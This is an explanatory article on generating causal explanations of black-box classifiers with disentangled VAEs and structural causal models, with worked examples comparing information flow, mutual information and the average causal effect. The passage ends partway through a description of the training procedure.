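# Causal explanations of black-box classifiers using disentangled generative models and structural causal models

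## What is a causal explanation of a black-box classifier?

A classifier is a trained model that takes an input, such as an image, and returns a probability for each of several classes. It is a black box to anyone who can query those probabilities but doesn't use the network's inner workings, though some explanation methods also need the gradient of the output with respect to the input. A causal explanation names aspects of the input that change the output when someone changes them. *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers* (O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues, 2020) adds the condition that the other aspects stay fixed. Such explanations are difficult mainly because an image comes as pixels, with no list of aspects, and because changing one thing in the world often changes others. A generative model of the inputs supplies the aspects, and a structural causal model defines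 what counts as a change.

### Why important pixels are not enough

The usual way to explain why a classifier labelled a handwritten digit a 3 rather than an 8 is a saliency map, which colours each pixel by its importance to the result. A popular version, Grad-CAM, uses the gradients flowing from a class score into the network's last convolutional layer to produce a heatmap, which it lays over the image (Carloni, 2025, *Human-Aligned Deep Learning*).

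Suppose a saliency map for an 8 highlights the left edge, where an 8 is closed and a 3 is open. The classifier could be responding to the closed loop or, equally, to the amount of ink, since a thicker pen darkens the same pixels. A slight rotation of the digit can also darken them. The map can't separate these explanations because it gives each pixel one number, and several aspects of the drawing affect each pixel. This is O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' main criticism of saliency maps. To tell whether the loop or the ink matters, someone would have to thicken a 3 without closing it, then close it without thickening it, and compare the outputs.

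The explanation is *post-hoc*, meaning that we produce it after training without changing the classifier. The alternative is to build a model whose computation is readable. A *local* explanation covers the classifier's output for one input ("why did this digit come out as an 8?"), while a *global* explanation covers its overall behaviour ("what separates 3s from 8s for this classifier?"). A set of aspects learned once can provide both. Varying an aspect across many images gives the global explanation, and the value of that aspect in one image gives the local explanation.

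Pixels can also be causes, and much current work treats them that way. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) uses a two-layer causal model in which pixels cause the classification, and looks for a smallest set of pixels that suffices for the classification when all the others are masked. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) starts with a brain scan that a model has wrongly labelled "no tumour" and looks for an approximately minimal change, to as few pixels as possible, that would change the label to "tumour". This may be the right kind of explanation for a clinician who wants to know where the model went wrong.

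Both works assume that pixels are causally independent of one another, which the 2025 paper calls the de facto approach in all black-box explanation tools. The assumption is reasonable for the classifier's input, since anyone can edit one pixel of a file without changing the rest. But it describes handwriting poorly, because closing a loop changes dozens of pixels together. *OCCAM* (2026) intervenes on concepts instead of pixels. It removes whole concepts from an image, records how the prediction changes, and aggregates the effects over many images into a global explanation, using only query access to the classifier. Removal suits concepts that are either present or absent, but stroke thickness varies by degree, so it helps to be able to adjust it gradually.

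### The variational autoencoder

A generative model turns a short code of numbers into an input that resembles the data. Each number in the code is a latent factor that can be adjusted. For images, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues use the variational autoencoder (VAE), introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013).

Under the model, every data point $x$ arises in two steps. First, a code $z$ is drawn from a fixed *prior* distribution $p(z)$, usually a standard Gaussian, whose coordinates are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Then $x$ is drawn from a distribution $p(x\mid z)$. A neural network, the *decoder*, computes the parameters of this distribution from $z$. For a black-and-white image of a digit, these parameters are the probabilities that each pixel is inked.

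Training should raise $\log p(x)$, the log-probability of the observed images. But $p(x)=\int p(x\mid z)\,p(z)\,dz$ integrates over every possible code $z$, which is intractable when a neural network computes $p(x\mid z)$. Kingma and Welling therefore add an *encoder* $q(z\mid x)$, a network that takes an image and returns a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each latent factor. These define a Gaussian distribution over the codes that might have produced the image.

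The objective needs one more tool. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ is the average, under $q$, of $\log(q/p)$. It is zero when the distributions coincide and positive otherwise. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) derives the objective in a few lines. Since $\log p(x)$ does not depend on $z$, averaging it over the encoder's codes leaves it unchanged. Replace $p(x)$ by $p(x,z)/p(z\mid x)$, multiply and divide by $q(z\mid x)$, and split the logarithm:

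$$\log p(x)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x)}\!\left[\log\frac{p(x,z)}{q(z\mid x)}\right]}_{\text{ELBO}}+D_{KL}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z\mid x)\big).$$

The divergence on the right cannot be negative, so the other term never exceeds $\log p(x)$. Hence its name, the *evidence lower bound* (ELBO). The gap between the two is exactly the encoder's error, its distance from the true distribution of codes given the image. Factoring $p(x,z)$ into $p(x\mid z)\,p(z)$ gives the form that people train with:

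$$\text{ELBO}=\mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x)}\big[\log p(x\mid z)\big]-D_{KL}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The expectation is the *reconstruction term*. It is high if the original image is probable under the result of encoding the image, drawing a code and decoding it. With a Gaussian decoder, the term is, up to a constant, a negative multiple of the squared difference between the image and its reconstruction. The *divergence term* penalises codes that stray from the prior. For one latent factor it equals $\tfrac12(\mu^2+\sigma^2-1-\ln\sigma^2)$, which is zero at $\mu=0,\ \sigma=1$ and about 2.3 for a narrow code far from the centre, such as $\mu=2,\ \sigma=0.5$. The two terms conflict because accurate reconstruction favours a precise code for each image, while the penalty favours codes that overlap around the origin.

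Explanation depends on this penalty. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) notes that it keeps the encoder from collapsing to a deterministic map and regularises the latent space so that the prior covers it well. To explain a classifier, we set a latent factor to a new value and decode the result. If no real images had codes in that region, the decoder would not have been trained there and could return something that is not a digit. The classifier would still return probabilities for it, but they would tell us very little. As an example of an explanation that relies on an impossible input, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues describe a loan applicant who learns that the bank would have approved him if he had made a negative number of late payments.

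### What disentanglement asks for

A VAE with a good ELBO can still have a latent coordinate that changes several aspects of the data at once. One coordinate might both thicken the stroke and close the loop, so we could not tell by varying it which change affected the classifier's output, just as we could not tell from the saliency map. In a *disentangled representation*, each latent factor controls a separate aspect of the data.

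The goal of disentangling factors of variation predates the VAE. *Representation Learning* (2012) describes an image as the product of light sources, object shapes and materials, and observes that such factors tend to change independently. It also distinguishes disentangling from learning invariant features, which are insensitive to whatever does not matter for the task. An explanation needs the irrelevant factors too, because finding that thickness has no effect on the output requires a thickness factor to vary.

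Researchers have not settled on a definition of disentanglement, as *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (2024) points out. Some definitions require that a change in one coordinate of the code correspond to a change in one real factor. Others, including the one in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), require that a change in one real factor move only one coordinate. A code can meet one requirement without meeting the other. If two coordinates both control thickness and nothing else, each coordinate corresponds to a single factor (the 2024 paper calls this *modularity*), but thickness is spread across two coordinates (a failure of *compactness*). A code can also be modular and compact but omit slant altogether, in which case it lacks *explicitness*.

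Modularity matters most for explaining a classifier, because the user changes one coordinate and attributes the change in the classifier's output to whatever changed in the image. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) defines disentanglement in this direction, requiring that varying one learned factor alter the decoded observation exactly as varying the corresponding source factors would. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues require only that the latent factors that affect the classifier's output, the *causal factors* $\alpha$, be separate from the *noncausal factors* $\beta$, which only help to represent the data. They do not require any single factor to match something a person could name.

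### Observing a value and setting it

Work on disentanglement usually assumes that the latent factors are mutually independent, as the survey *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023) records. Plenty of things worth naming are not. A *structural causal model* (SCM) is the standard way to write down which variables influence which. Parafita and Vitrià (2019), in *Explaining Visual Models by Causal Attribution*, define it as a set of variables $X_i$, each with an equation

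$$X_i=f_i(Pa_i,\,E_i),$$

where $Pa_i$ are the direct causes of $X_i$ and $E_i$ is a noise term independent of all the others. Drawing an arrow from each cause to its effect gives the model's graph, which must contain no loops.

Their example, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is a wet floor. The season influences whether it rains and whether the neighbours run their sprinkler, which they do only in the dry season. Rain or the sprinkler makes the floor wet, and a wet floor is slippery. To see what the graph is for, suppose that half of all days fall in the dry season, and that it rains on 10% of dry-season days and 70% of rainy-season days. Suppose also that the sprinkler runs on half of dry-season days, regardless of whether it rains.

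Seeing that the sprinkler is off gives evidence about the season. Two thirds of days with the sprinkler off are in the rainy season, so the chance of rain is 50%, and so is the chance of a wet floor. Switching the sprinkler off regardless of the day doesn't change the probability that it is the rainy season, so the chance of rain is 40%, and the floor is wet on 40% of days. This action is written $do(\text{sprinkler}=\text{off})$. It is an *intervention*, which replaces one variable's equation with a constant, deleting the arrows that point into that variable, and leaves every other equation unchanged.

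A *counterfactual* concerns a particular day. It was summer, there was no rain, the sprinkler was on and the floor was slippery; would it have been slippery had we turned the sprinkler off? The model keeps the noise terms that fit that day, makes the intervention, and recomputes the rest. There is still no rain, so the floor is dry and not slippery. (The computation has three steps, which become important once latent factors cause one another.)

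The explanation literature also uses "counterfactual" in another sense. A *counterfactual explanation* of a classifier is the smallest change to an input that gives a different prediction, such as the increase in income that would have led a bank's model to approve a loan. Carloni, Berti and Colantonio (2023), in *The role of causality in explainable artificial intelligence*, call this quite distinct from the causal meaning. We compute a causal counterfactual by changing a factor, following the consequences, and then reading off the output, which may not change at all. For a counterfactual explanation, we instead choose the output first and search for a similar input that produces it.

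Parafita and Vitrià object that such a search can pick out the wrong factor. Imagine a classifier of faces that responds only to beards. A search among realistic images for a face with the opposite label may well return one with a beard and short hair, because the two often occur together. Someone comparing it with the original would then count the haircut among the reasons for the new label, even though changing the hair length while keeping the beard fixed would have no effect. The search does not isolate a cause, but it can still be useful, since a loan applicant may care more about how to get approved than about which change was responsible.

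### Measuring dependence in bits

Some factors will matter more than others, so the explanation needs a measure of how much. The one that O'Shaughnessy and colleagues adopt comes from information theory. The *entropy* of a variable is its average unpredictability,

$$H(Y)=-\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y).$$

A fair coin has entropy $-\tfrac12\log_2\tfrac12-\tfrac12\log_2\tfrac12=1$ bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, and a two-headed coin has none.

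*Mutual information* is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces the entropy of another:

$$I(X;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid X)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}\right].$$

If a friend tosses a fair coin out of sight and always reports the result correctly, the report and the coin share 1 bit of information. If one report in ten is wrong, whether the coin lands heads or tails, they share 0.53 bits. A second, unrelated coin shares no information with the first. Similarly, if a classifier returned 3 and 8 equally often, a latent factor that determined which it returned would share 1 bit with the output, and an irrelevant thickness factor would share none.

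Mutual information is symmetric, and by itself it is not evidence of causation. With the invented numbers above, rain and the sprinkler have about 0.10 bits of mutual information, all of it due to the season, although neither influences the other. Information flow, the causal version of the measure, replaces the observed distributions with those that result from interventions, and it is zero between the sprinkler and rain.

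### From latent factors to the output

The parts now fit into one graph, the one that O'Shaughnessy and colleagues use:

$$(\alpha,\beta)\;\longrightarrow\;X\;\longrightarrow\;Y.$$

The latent factors have no causes within the model and do not influence each other. The decoder turns them into an input $X$, and the classifier turns $X$ into an output $Y$. To explain the classifier, we intervene on one factor by setting its value, decode, query the classifier, and compare the outputs.

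$Y$ here is the classifier's output, not the true label. If a badly trained classifier returns 8 for every 3 written with a thick pen, then thickness is a cause of its output, and a correct explanation has to include it, even though thickness has nothing to do with which digit the writer meant. In a synthetic data set that Parafita and Vitrià built from pictures of coloured shapes, a weighted coin toss decided the true class of each picture, and the class then influenced other features, including the hue of the floor. Nothing in the picture caused the label, but for one picture that the classifier got wrong, floor hue was the only factor that corrected the output when changed on its own.

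## How is the influence of a latent factor on the classifier measured?

We can see whether a latent factor changes the classifier's output for one image by decoding the image twice, with a low and then a high value of that factor. To rank factors by their influence, or to train a generative model in which some factors have a large influence, we need a single number that covers all images. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues use *information flow*, which *Information Flows in Causal Networks* (Ay and Polani, 2006) defines for causal graphs of any shape. In the graph that O'Shaughnessy and colleagues chose, information flow reduces to ordinary mutual information. This makes it easy to compute, but it also led reviewers to doubt whether the method has anything to do with causality.

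### Choosing the graph

Measuring information flow requires a causal graph, because the graph determines what else changes when we set a variable. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues give three principles for choosing one. First, the graph should describe the functional structure of the data, not just which quantities vary together. Second, the explanation should be derived from the classifier's output, not the true classes. Third, the graph should contain a causal path from the input to the output, because a classifier computes its output from its input. These principles lead to the graph introduced earlier, $(\alpha,\beta)\to X\to Y$, with $\alpha$ independent of $\beta$.

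Nobody is likely to dispute the part of the graph from $X$ to $Y$, since anyone can run the classifier and see that its output depends on the input. The requirement of functional structure is harder to meet. The graph is correct for images that the decoder produces, because a program draws $\alpha$ and $\beta$ separately, then runs the decoder and the classifier in turn. For photographs, the graph is an assumption that is often false. For instance, age affects hair colour, but the graph doesn't allow an arrow between two latent factors.

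The causal factors $\alpha$ and the noncausal factors $\beta$ occupy the same position in the graph, so we can only tell them apart by the functions that relate the variables. Ideally the classifier responds only to features of the image that $\alpha$ controls, so changing $\beta$ changes the image but not the output. Training encourages this by rewarding the influence of $\alpha$, but it doesn't penalise the influence of $\beta$, so we have to measure that influence too rather than assume it is zero.

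### Information flow

Ay and Polani observe that two parts of a system can share information because of a common past, as rain and the sprinkler did, even when no information passes between them. They compare the problem to tracking water through a river. Hydrologists add a dye that the river does not normally contain and look for where it turns up. The dye corresponds to an intervention, which sets a variable to a value that does not depend on the rest of the system.

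For two sets of variables $U$ and $V$, the information flow is

$$I(U\to V)=\sum_u p(u)\sum_v p(v\mid do(u))\,\log_2\frac{p(v\mid do(u))}{\sum_{u'}p(u')\,p(v\mid do(u'))}.$$

The flow is computed from the distributions of $V$ that result from setting $U$ to each of its values $u$. The denominator is the average of these distributions, weighted by the usual probability of each $u$. The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution for one setting and this average, and the outer sum averages the divergences with the same weights. If every setting of $U$ produces the same distribution of $V$, the flow is zero.

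Suppose that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fair coins, and that the classifier gives class 1 a probability of 0.9 when $\alpha=1$ and 0.1 when $\alpha=0$, whatever the value of $\beta$. Averaged over both settings of $\alpha$, the probability of class 1 is 0.5. Setting $\alpha=1$ contributes

$$0.9\log_2\frac{0.9}{0.5}+0.1\log_2\frac{0.1}{0.5}=0.763-0.232=0.531,$$

and setting $\alpha=0$ contributes the same by symmetry, so the flow from $\alpha$ is 0.531 bits. Setting $\beta$ to either value leaves the probability of class 1 at 0.5. Every logarithm is then $\log_2 1$, and the flow from $\beta$ is zero.

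$Y$ is a class drawn from the classifier's probabilities, not the most probable class, so the flow also reflects changes in confidence. If $\alpha$ moved the probability of class 1 between 0.6 and 0.9, the predicted label would never change, but the flow would still be 0.09 bits.

### Why the flow equals mutual information in this graph

The equality takes only a few lines to prove. The graph gives the joint distribution

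$$p(\alpha,\beta,x,y)=p(\alpha)\,p(\beta)\,p(x\mid\alpha,\beta)\,p(y\mid x).$$

Setting $\alpha$ by intervention removes the factor $p(\alpha)$ and leaves the others alone. Summing over everything except the output gives

$$p(y\mid do(\alpha))=\iint p(y\mid x)\,p(x\mid\alpha,\beta)\,p(\beta)\,dx\,d\beta.$$

If we merely observe $\alpha$, the probability rules give

$$p(y\mid\alpha)=\iint p(y\mid x)\,p(x\mid\alpha,\beta)\,p(\beta\mid\alpha)\,dx\,d\beta.$$

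The only difference is that the second expression contains $p(\beta\mid\alpha)$ where the first has $p(\beta)$. Since $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are independent, these are equal, and so $p(y\mid do(\alpha))=p(y\mid\alpha)$. The denominator in the definition of information flow then becomes the average of $p(y\mid\alpha')$ over $\alpha'$, which is $p(y)$. Multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by $p(\alpha)$ gives

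$$I(\alpha\to Y)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{p(\alpha,y)}{p(\alpha)\,p(y)}\right]=I(\alpha;Y).$$

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues reach the same result through the do-calculus, Pearl's set of rules for exchanging interventions and observations. Under one rule, we can replace $do(\alpha)$ with $\alpha$ if $\alpha$ and $Y$ become independent once we delete the arrows leaving $\alpha$. Deleting them here leaves $\alpha$ connected to nothing, so the condition holds. They also prove a version in which an intervention fixes $\beta$, $I(\alpha\to Y\mid do(\beta))=I(\alpha;Y\mid\beta)$. The right-hand side is the *conditional* mutual information, the average amount we learn about $Y$ from $\alpha$ when we already know $\beta$.

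### What happens when the factors are correlated

The proof fails without independence. Consider again the face classifier that responds only to beards, and call its output for bearded faces class 1. Suppose half of all faces have a beard, half have short hair, and 80% have both or neither. Then 80% of short-haired faces and 20% of long-haired ones are in class 1. Knowing the hair length reduces the entropy of the output from 1 bit to 0.722 bits, so hair length and the output share 0.278 bits of mutual information. If beards and short hair go together because of a common cause, such as sex, cutting someone's hair does not affect their beard. The probability of class 1 is then 0.5 whichever hair length we set, so the flow is zero.

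This zero depends on why hair length and beards are correlated. Suppose instead that the faces come from a character editor in which choosing short hair adds a beard 80% of the time and choosing long hair adds one 20% of the time. The proportions of faces are the same as before, but setting the hair length now changes the probability of a beard, and the flow is 0.278 bits. No amount of data on faces and outputs could distinguish the two cases without a causal graph or an experiment.

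*Directed Information* (2026) expresses the gap between observing and intervening as an amount of information, for two processes that develop over time. Their mutual information is the sum of the information flowing from the first to the second and the information flowing back. The backward flow equals the average gap between conditioning on the first process and intervening on it. Mutual information measures influence only if no other source of dependence contributes to it. This condition holds in O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' graph because no arrow enters $\alpha$ and no third variable affects both $\alpha$ and $Y$.

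The estimate also depends on which codes we use. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues draw theirs from the prior, a Gaussian with independent coordinates, decode them, and average the classifier's probabilities. The equality holds for these codes but may not hold for the codes that the encoder assigns to real photographs. If beards and short hair go together in the photographs, their coordinates may well be correlated, and a hair coordinate could then share information with the classifier's output without influencing it.

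### The average causal effect

A more familiar measure is the *average causal effect* (ACE). For a binary factor and a binary output it is

$$P(Y=1\mid do(\alpha=1))-P(Y=1\mid do(\alpha=0)).$$

With the two fair coins above, the ACE of $\alpha$ is $0.9-0.1=0.8$, which I think most people would find easier to interpret than 0.531 bits. Its sign also shows whether $\alpha=1$ makes class 1 more or less likely, whereas the flow would be the same in either case. For a binary factor and a two-class output, the ACE detects every effect that the flow does, since both are zero only when the two settings give the same probability.

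But latent factors usually take many values, and the ACE compares only two of them. Let $\alpha$ be $-1$, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the classifier return class 1 only at 0, as it might if $\alpha$ were the slant of a letter and the classifier accepted only upright letters. The ACE of moving $\alpha$ from $-1$ to 1 is zero. The flow is 0.918 bits, which is the full entropy of the output, because $\alpha$ completely determines the output. Moving $\alpha$ from $-1$ to 0 has an effect of 1, so computing the ACE for every pair of values would reveal the influence, but the effects would still have to be combined into one number.

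Averaging the output itself causes another problem. For a real-valued output, the ACE is a difference in means, so it does not reflect changes in the rest of the distribution, as Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012) point out in *Quantifying causal influences*. Suppose a classifier with classes numbered 1, 2 and 3 always returns 2 when $\alpha=0$, and returns 1 or 3 with equal probability when $\alpha=1$. The mean is 2 either way, although the flow is 1 bit. Analysis of variance, which measures how much of the output's variance comes from differences between such means, would also give zero. We could avoid this by computing a separate effect for each class. The flow doesn't require this step because it depends only on the probabilities of the classes, not on how we number them.

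O'Shaughnessy and colleagues reject the ACE and analysis of variance for this reason. They want a measure that captures functional dependence completely and includes indirect influence, because $\alpha$ affects $Y$ only through the image. Janzing and colleagues' measure gives a strength to each arrow, but no arrow runs from $\alpha$ to $Y$. Information flow applies to any two sets of nodes, however far apart they are in the graph, so it covers this case.

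Unlike the ACE between two chosen values, the flow also depends on how often the factor takes each value. If $\alpha$ has a standard Gaussian prior and changes the output only when it exceeds 3, it does so for about one code in 740, and the flow is 0.015 bits. *Conditional Dependence via Shannon Capacity* (2016) considers two alternatives: replacing the factor's usual distribution with a uniform one, or using the *channel capacity*, the largest mutual information that any distribution of the factor could produce. The capacity here is 1 bit, because $\alpha$ could be distributed so that each output occurs half of the time. Janzing and colleagues call this potential influence, as opposed to factual influence, and prefer to measure factual influence because the effects of rare values are hard to estimate from sparse data. Sparse data is less of a problem with a decoder, since we can generate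 as many rare codes as we like, but there may be very few real images at such codes, which makes it unclear whether the decoded pictures mean anything. The prior is a reasonable default, but extreme values of a factor can be decisive even when the flow is low.

### Factors that act only together

A more serious problem is that the flow from $\alpha$ can be zero even when changing $\alpha$ always changes the output. Let $\alpha$ and $\beta$ be independent fair coins, and let the classifier return 1 exactly when they differ (their *exclusive-or*). A classifier that detects whether a digit has a different colour from its background would behave like this if there were only two colours. Whatever value we give $\alpha$, the output is 1 half the time, so $I(\alpha;Y)=0$. But if we hold $\beta$ fixed, flipping $\alpha$ always flips the output, and $I(\alpha;Y\mid\beta)=1$ bit.

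Janzing and colleagues use this example to rule out the ACE, and almost the same one to argue against information flow. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues cite them for the limitations of the ACE, yet they replace it with information flow, which fails the same test. Janzing and colleagues propose to measure an arrow's strength by cutting it and giving the effect a random value from the cause's usual distribution in place of the cause's actual value. The strength is the divergence between the original joint distribution and the new one. They prove that for two independent causes this equals the conditional mutual information. If we leave out the image and treat $\alpha$ and $\beta$ as direct causes of the output, their measure therefore gives $I(\alpha;Y\mid\beta)$, whereas O'Shaughnessy and colleagues maximise $I(\alpha;Y)$.

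O'Shaughnessy and colleagues do discuss alternatives in an appendix. With $K$ causal factors, we can measure the influence of all of them jointly, or measure each separately and take the mean. We can also condition on the remaining factors or not. This gives four variants:

- joint, unconditional: $\mathcal C=I(\alpha;Y)$, the one that they use;
- separate, unconditional: $\mathcal C_{iu}=\frac1K\sum_i I(\alpha_i;Y)$;
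- joint, conditional: $\mathcal C_{jc}=I(\alpha;Y\mid\beta)$;
- separate, conditional: $\mathcal C_{ic}=\frac1K\sum_i I(\alpha_i;Y\mid\alpha_{\neg i},\beta)$, where $\alpha_{\neg i}$ stands for all causal factors except $\alpha_i$.

The table gives their values in bits for four simple classifiers, where $\alpha_1$, $\alpha_2$ and $\beta$ are independent fair coins.

| The classifier returns 1 when | $\mathcal C$ | $\mathcal C_{iu}$ | $\mathcal C_{jc}$ | $\mathcal C_{ic}$ |
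|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha_1=1$ | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are both 1 | 0.811 | 0.311 | 0.811 | 0.5 |
| $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ differ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $\alpha_1$ and $\beta$ differ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

$\mathcal C$ is zero only in the last row, where a causal factor interacts with a noncausal one. When both interacting factors belong to $\alpha$, $\mathcal C$ is the full 1 bit. Training a generative model to increase $\mathcal C$ therefore favors putting both factors in $\alpha$, if $\alpha$ has enough coordinates. This limits the problem, but measuring the flow from one factor at a time can still give zero for a factor that matters. To conclude that $\beta$ is irrelevant, we would need $I(\beta;Y\mid\alpha)$ to be close to zero, not only $I(\beta;Y)$.

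The joint variants differ by a quantity that we can find from the chain rule for mutual information. What $\alpha$ reveals about $\beta$ and $Y$ together is $I(\alpha;\beta)+I(\alpha;Y\mid\beta)$ if we count $\beta$ first, and $I(\alpha;Y)+I(\alpha;\beta\mid Y)$ if we count $Y$ first. Since $I(\alpha;\beta)=0$,

$$\mathcal C_{jc}=\mathcal C+I(\alpha;\beta\mid Y).$$

The extra term measures how far independent factors become dependent once we know the output. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues give the example of an auction where a painting's beauty and historical value, which are independent, determine whether it sells. If a painting sold and has no historical value, it is probably beautiful. To add numbers, suppose that half of the paintings are beautiful, half are historic, and a painting sells if it is either. Then two thirds of the sold paintings are beautiful, but every sold painting without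 historical value is beautiful.

Proposition 4(c) in the appendix mistakenly has the separate conditional variant $\mathcal C_{ic}$ on the left of the equation instead of the joint one, $\mathcal C_{jc}$. The proof starts from $I(Y;\alpha\mid\beta)$, which is $\mathcal C_{jc}$, and is correct for that variant. The first row of the table is a counterexample to the printed equation, since $\mathcal C$ is 1 and $I(\alpha;\beta\mid Y)$ is 0, but $\mathcal C_{ic}$ is 0.5. With a single causal factor, the two variants are identical. The mistake doesn't affect the method, which uses $\mathcal C$.

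O'Shaughnessy and colleagues decide against the conditional variant because, they argue, its extra term would encourage complex interactions between factors within each group of similarly classified inputs. Beauty and historical value may interact in this way, but they do not expect learned factors to correspond to such meaningful features. This is a sensible argument about which explanations will be easy to read, but it doesn't answer the objection that $\mathcal C$ can miss a real dependence, which their requirement of completeness was supposed to prevent. The choice makes no difference in some cases, such as a linear decoder and a classifier with one straight boundary, for which they computed all four variants and found that the same directions for $\alpha$ and $\beta$ maximise each of them.

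Conditional mutual information can also understate a factor's influence when the factors are correlated. In the face classifier above, the beard alone determines the output, but its conditional mutual information with the output given hair length is only 0.722 bits. It would be zero if beards and short hair always occurred together. Ay and Polani's version, which sets hair length by intervention, gives 1 bit if a common cause links the features and 0.722 bits if hair length influences beards. Janzing and colleagues object that the strength of an arrow should not depend on why its cause is correlated with the other causes. Measuring influence by cutting the arrow from beard to output gives 1 bit in every case.

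*Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains* (2026) later applied their measure to influence between latent factors, using concepts learned from social survey data. It finds that economic hardship and demographics both strongly influence cultural conservatism, but that hardship has a negligible influence on demographics. The two influences on conservatism vary substantially between countries. These differences are hard to interpret from the measure alone, because it depends both on how the effect responds to its causes and on how common each combination of causes is.

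### Is it only correlation?

The reviewers of O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' paper at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, mostly accepted the mathematics but questioned the word "causal". One argued that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are root nodes, with no causes of their own, which makes the $do$ operation and counterfactuals trivial. Another objected that mutual information measures association and so can never measure causality. A third considered the equality of flow and mutual information more an observation than a result. The fourth suggested calling the factors "informative" instead, partly because readers might otherwise expect the method to find causal connections between features. After the rebuttal, the chair who summarised the reviews still wrote of "the feeling that causality is not really needed here", though all four reviewers leaned towards acceptance.

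Mutual information measures association, which is not causal in general, but here it reflects the effect of $\alpha$ on the output because a random number generator chooses $\alpha$. Nothing else in the program can influence that choice, so no common cause could explain an association between $\alpha$ and the output. In a randomised drug trial, the association between treatment and recovery measures the effect of the treatment for the same reason. We can also check the effect by intervening directly on the system, changing one coordinate of $\alpha$ while keeping the others fixed and running the decoder and classifier again.

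Being able to run the system also lets us test combinations that never occur in the data. In one of Ay and Polani's examples, two nodes copy the same coin. In the first version of the system, an output node always copies the first node. In the second, it copies the first node when the two agree and tosses its own coin when they don't. The two nodes always agree unless we intervene, so both versions produce the same observations. But if we intervene on the second node and measure the flow from the first node to the output, we get 1 bit for the first version and 0.31 bits for the second. A decoder accepts any combination of latent values, so we can create the missing combinations and see how the classifier responds, though the resulting images may not resemble real ones.

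The reviewer who called the causal apparatus trivial has a stronger case. In this graph, setting $\alpha$ and observing it always lead to the same distribution, and someone who had never heard of structural causal models could have chosen to maximise $I(\alpha;Y)$. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues themselves note that earlier explanation methods used the same quantity as a heuristic. I think the causal derivation is useful mainly because it shows that the heuristic relies on the factors being independent, so we can predict when it will fail.

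The measured influence proves very little about the world outside the two networks. Suppose that a classifier responds only to grey hair, and that a generative model has independent coordinates for age and hair colour. Changing the age coordinate adds wrinkles but leaves the hair brown, so the flow from age to the output is zero, which is correct for the images that the decoder produces. But if we photographed the same person thirty years later, their hair would probably have turned grey and the output would have changed. To predict this with the model, we would have to add an arrow from age to hair colour and know how age affects hair colour, which we cannot learn from the classifier's outputs.

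## How is the generative model trained to explain a classifier?

An ordinary VAE learns factors that describe the images, but it is trained without the classifier, so the classifier's output may depend slightly on every factor. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues add a term to the training objective that rewards information flow from $\alpha$ to the classifier's output, so the decoder learns to use $\alpha$ for the features that affect that output.

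### The objective

The decoder $g$ turns a code $(\alpha,\beta)$ into an input. Training looks for the decoder that maximises

$$\mathcal C(\alpha,Y)+\lambda\,\mathcal D\big(p(g(\alpha,\beta)),\,p(X)\big).$$

Here $\mathcal C$ is the information flow, which equals $I(\alpha;Y)$ in their graph. $\mathcal D$ is the *data fidelity term*, which increases as the generated inputs match the data more closely. For images, they use the ELBO. The user chooses the weight $\lambda$.

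If $\lambda$ is too small, the explanation may have nothing to do with real images, because $\mathcal C$ depends only on images the decoder generates. Suppose the classifier confidently returns 3 for one pattern of noise and 8 for another. A decoder that produced the first pattern for negative $\alpha$ and the second for positive $\alpha$ would achieve the maximum influence of 1 bit without ever generating a digit. Only the data fidelity term rules this out. If $\lambda$ is too large, the model is effectively an ordinary VAE. The ELBO treats $\alpha$ and $\beta$ alike, so $\mathcal D$ doesn't depend on which coordinates we call causal.

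The value of $\lambda$ is hard to interpret by itself because the two terms have different scales. With two classes, $\mathcal C$ cannot exceed $\ln 2\approx0.69$ nats (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits), whereas the ELBO of a small digit image sums contributions from 784 pixels. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues use 0.05 for 3s and 8s, but this does not make data fidelity a twentieth as important as influence.

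The method works with any data set of suitable inputs. It does not need the classifier's training data, which is often confidential, though one reviewer of O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' paper objected that it did. However, the explanation covers only the aspects that vary in the data set used. If one person wrote all the digits with the same pen, we would not find out whether the classifier responds to stroke thickness.

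The influence term also works beyond images. *OrphicX* (2022) trains a generative model in a similar way to explain neural networks that classify graphs, using compact subgraphs as explanations. It combines information flow with the backdoor adjustment formula, which computes the effect of an intervention by averaging over confounding variables.

### One training step

Computing $\mathcal C$ exactly would require an integral over every code and every image, so O'Shaughnessy and colleagues estimate it from samples at each step:

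1. Draw a value of $\alpha$ from its Gaussian prior.
2. Keep this $\alpha$, draw several values of $\beta$, and decode each pair into an image.
3. Give the images to the classifier and average the class probabilities that it returns. The average estimates $p(y\mid\alpha)$.
4. Repeat for many values of $\alpha$, and average the results to estimate $p(y)$.
5. Subtract the average entropy of the distributions from step 3 from the entropy of the distribution from step 4.

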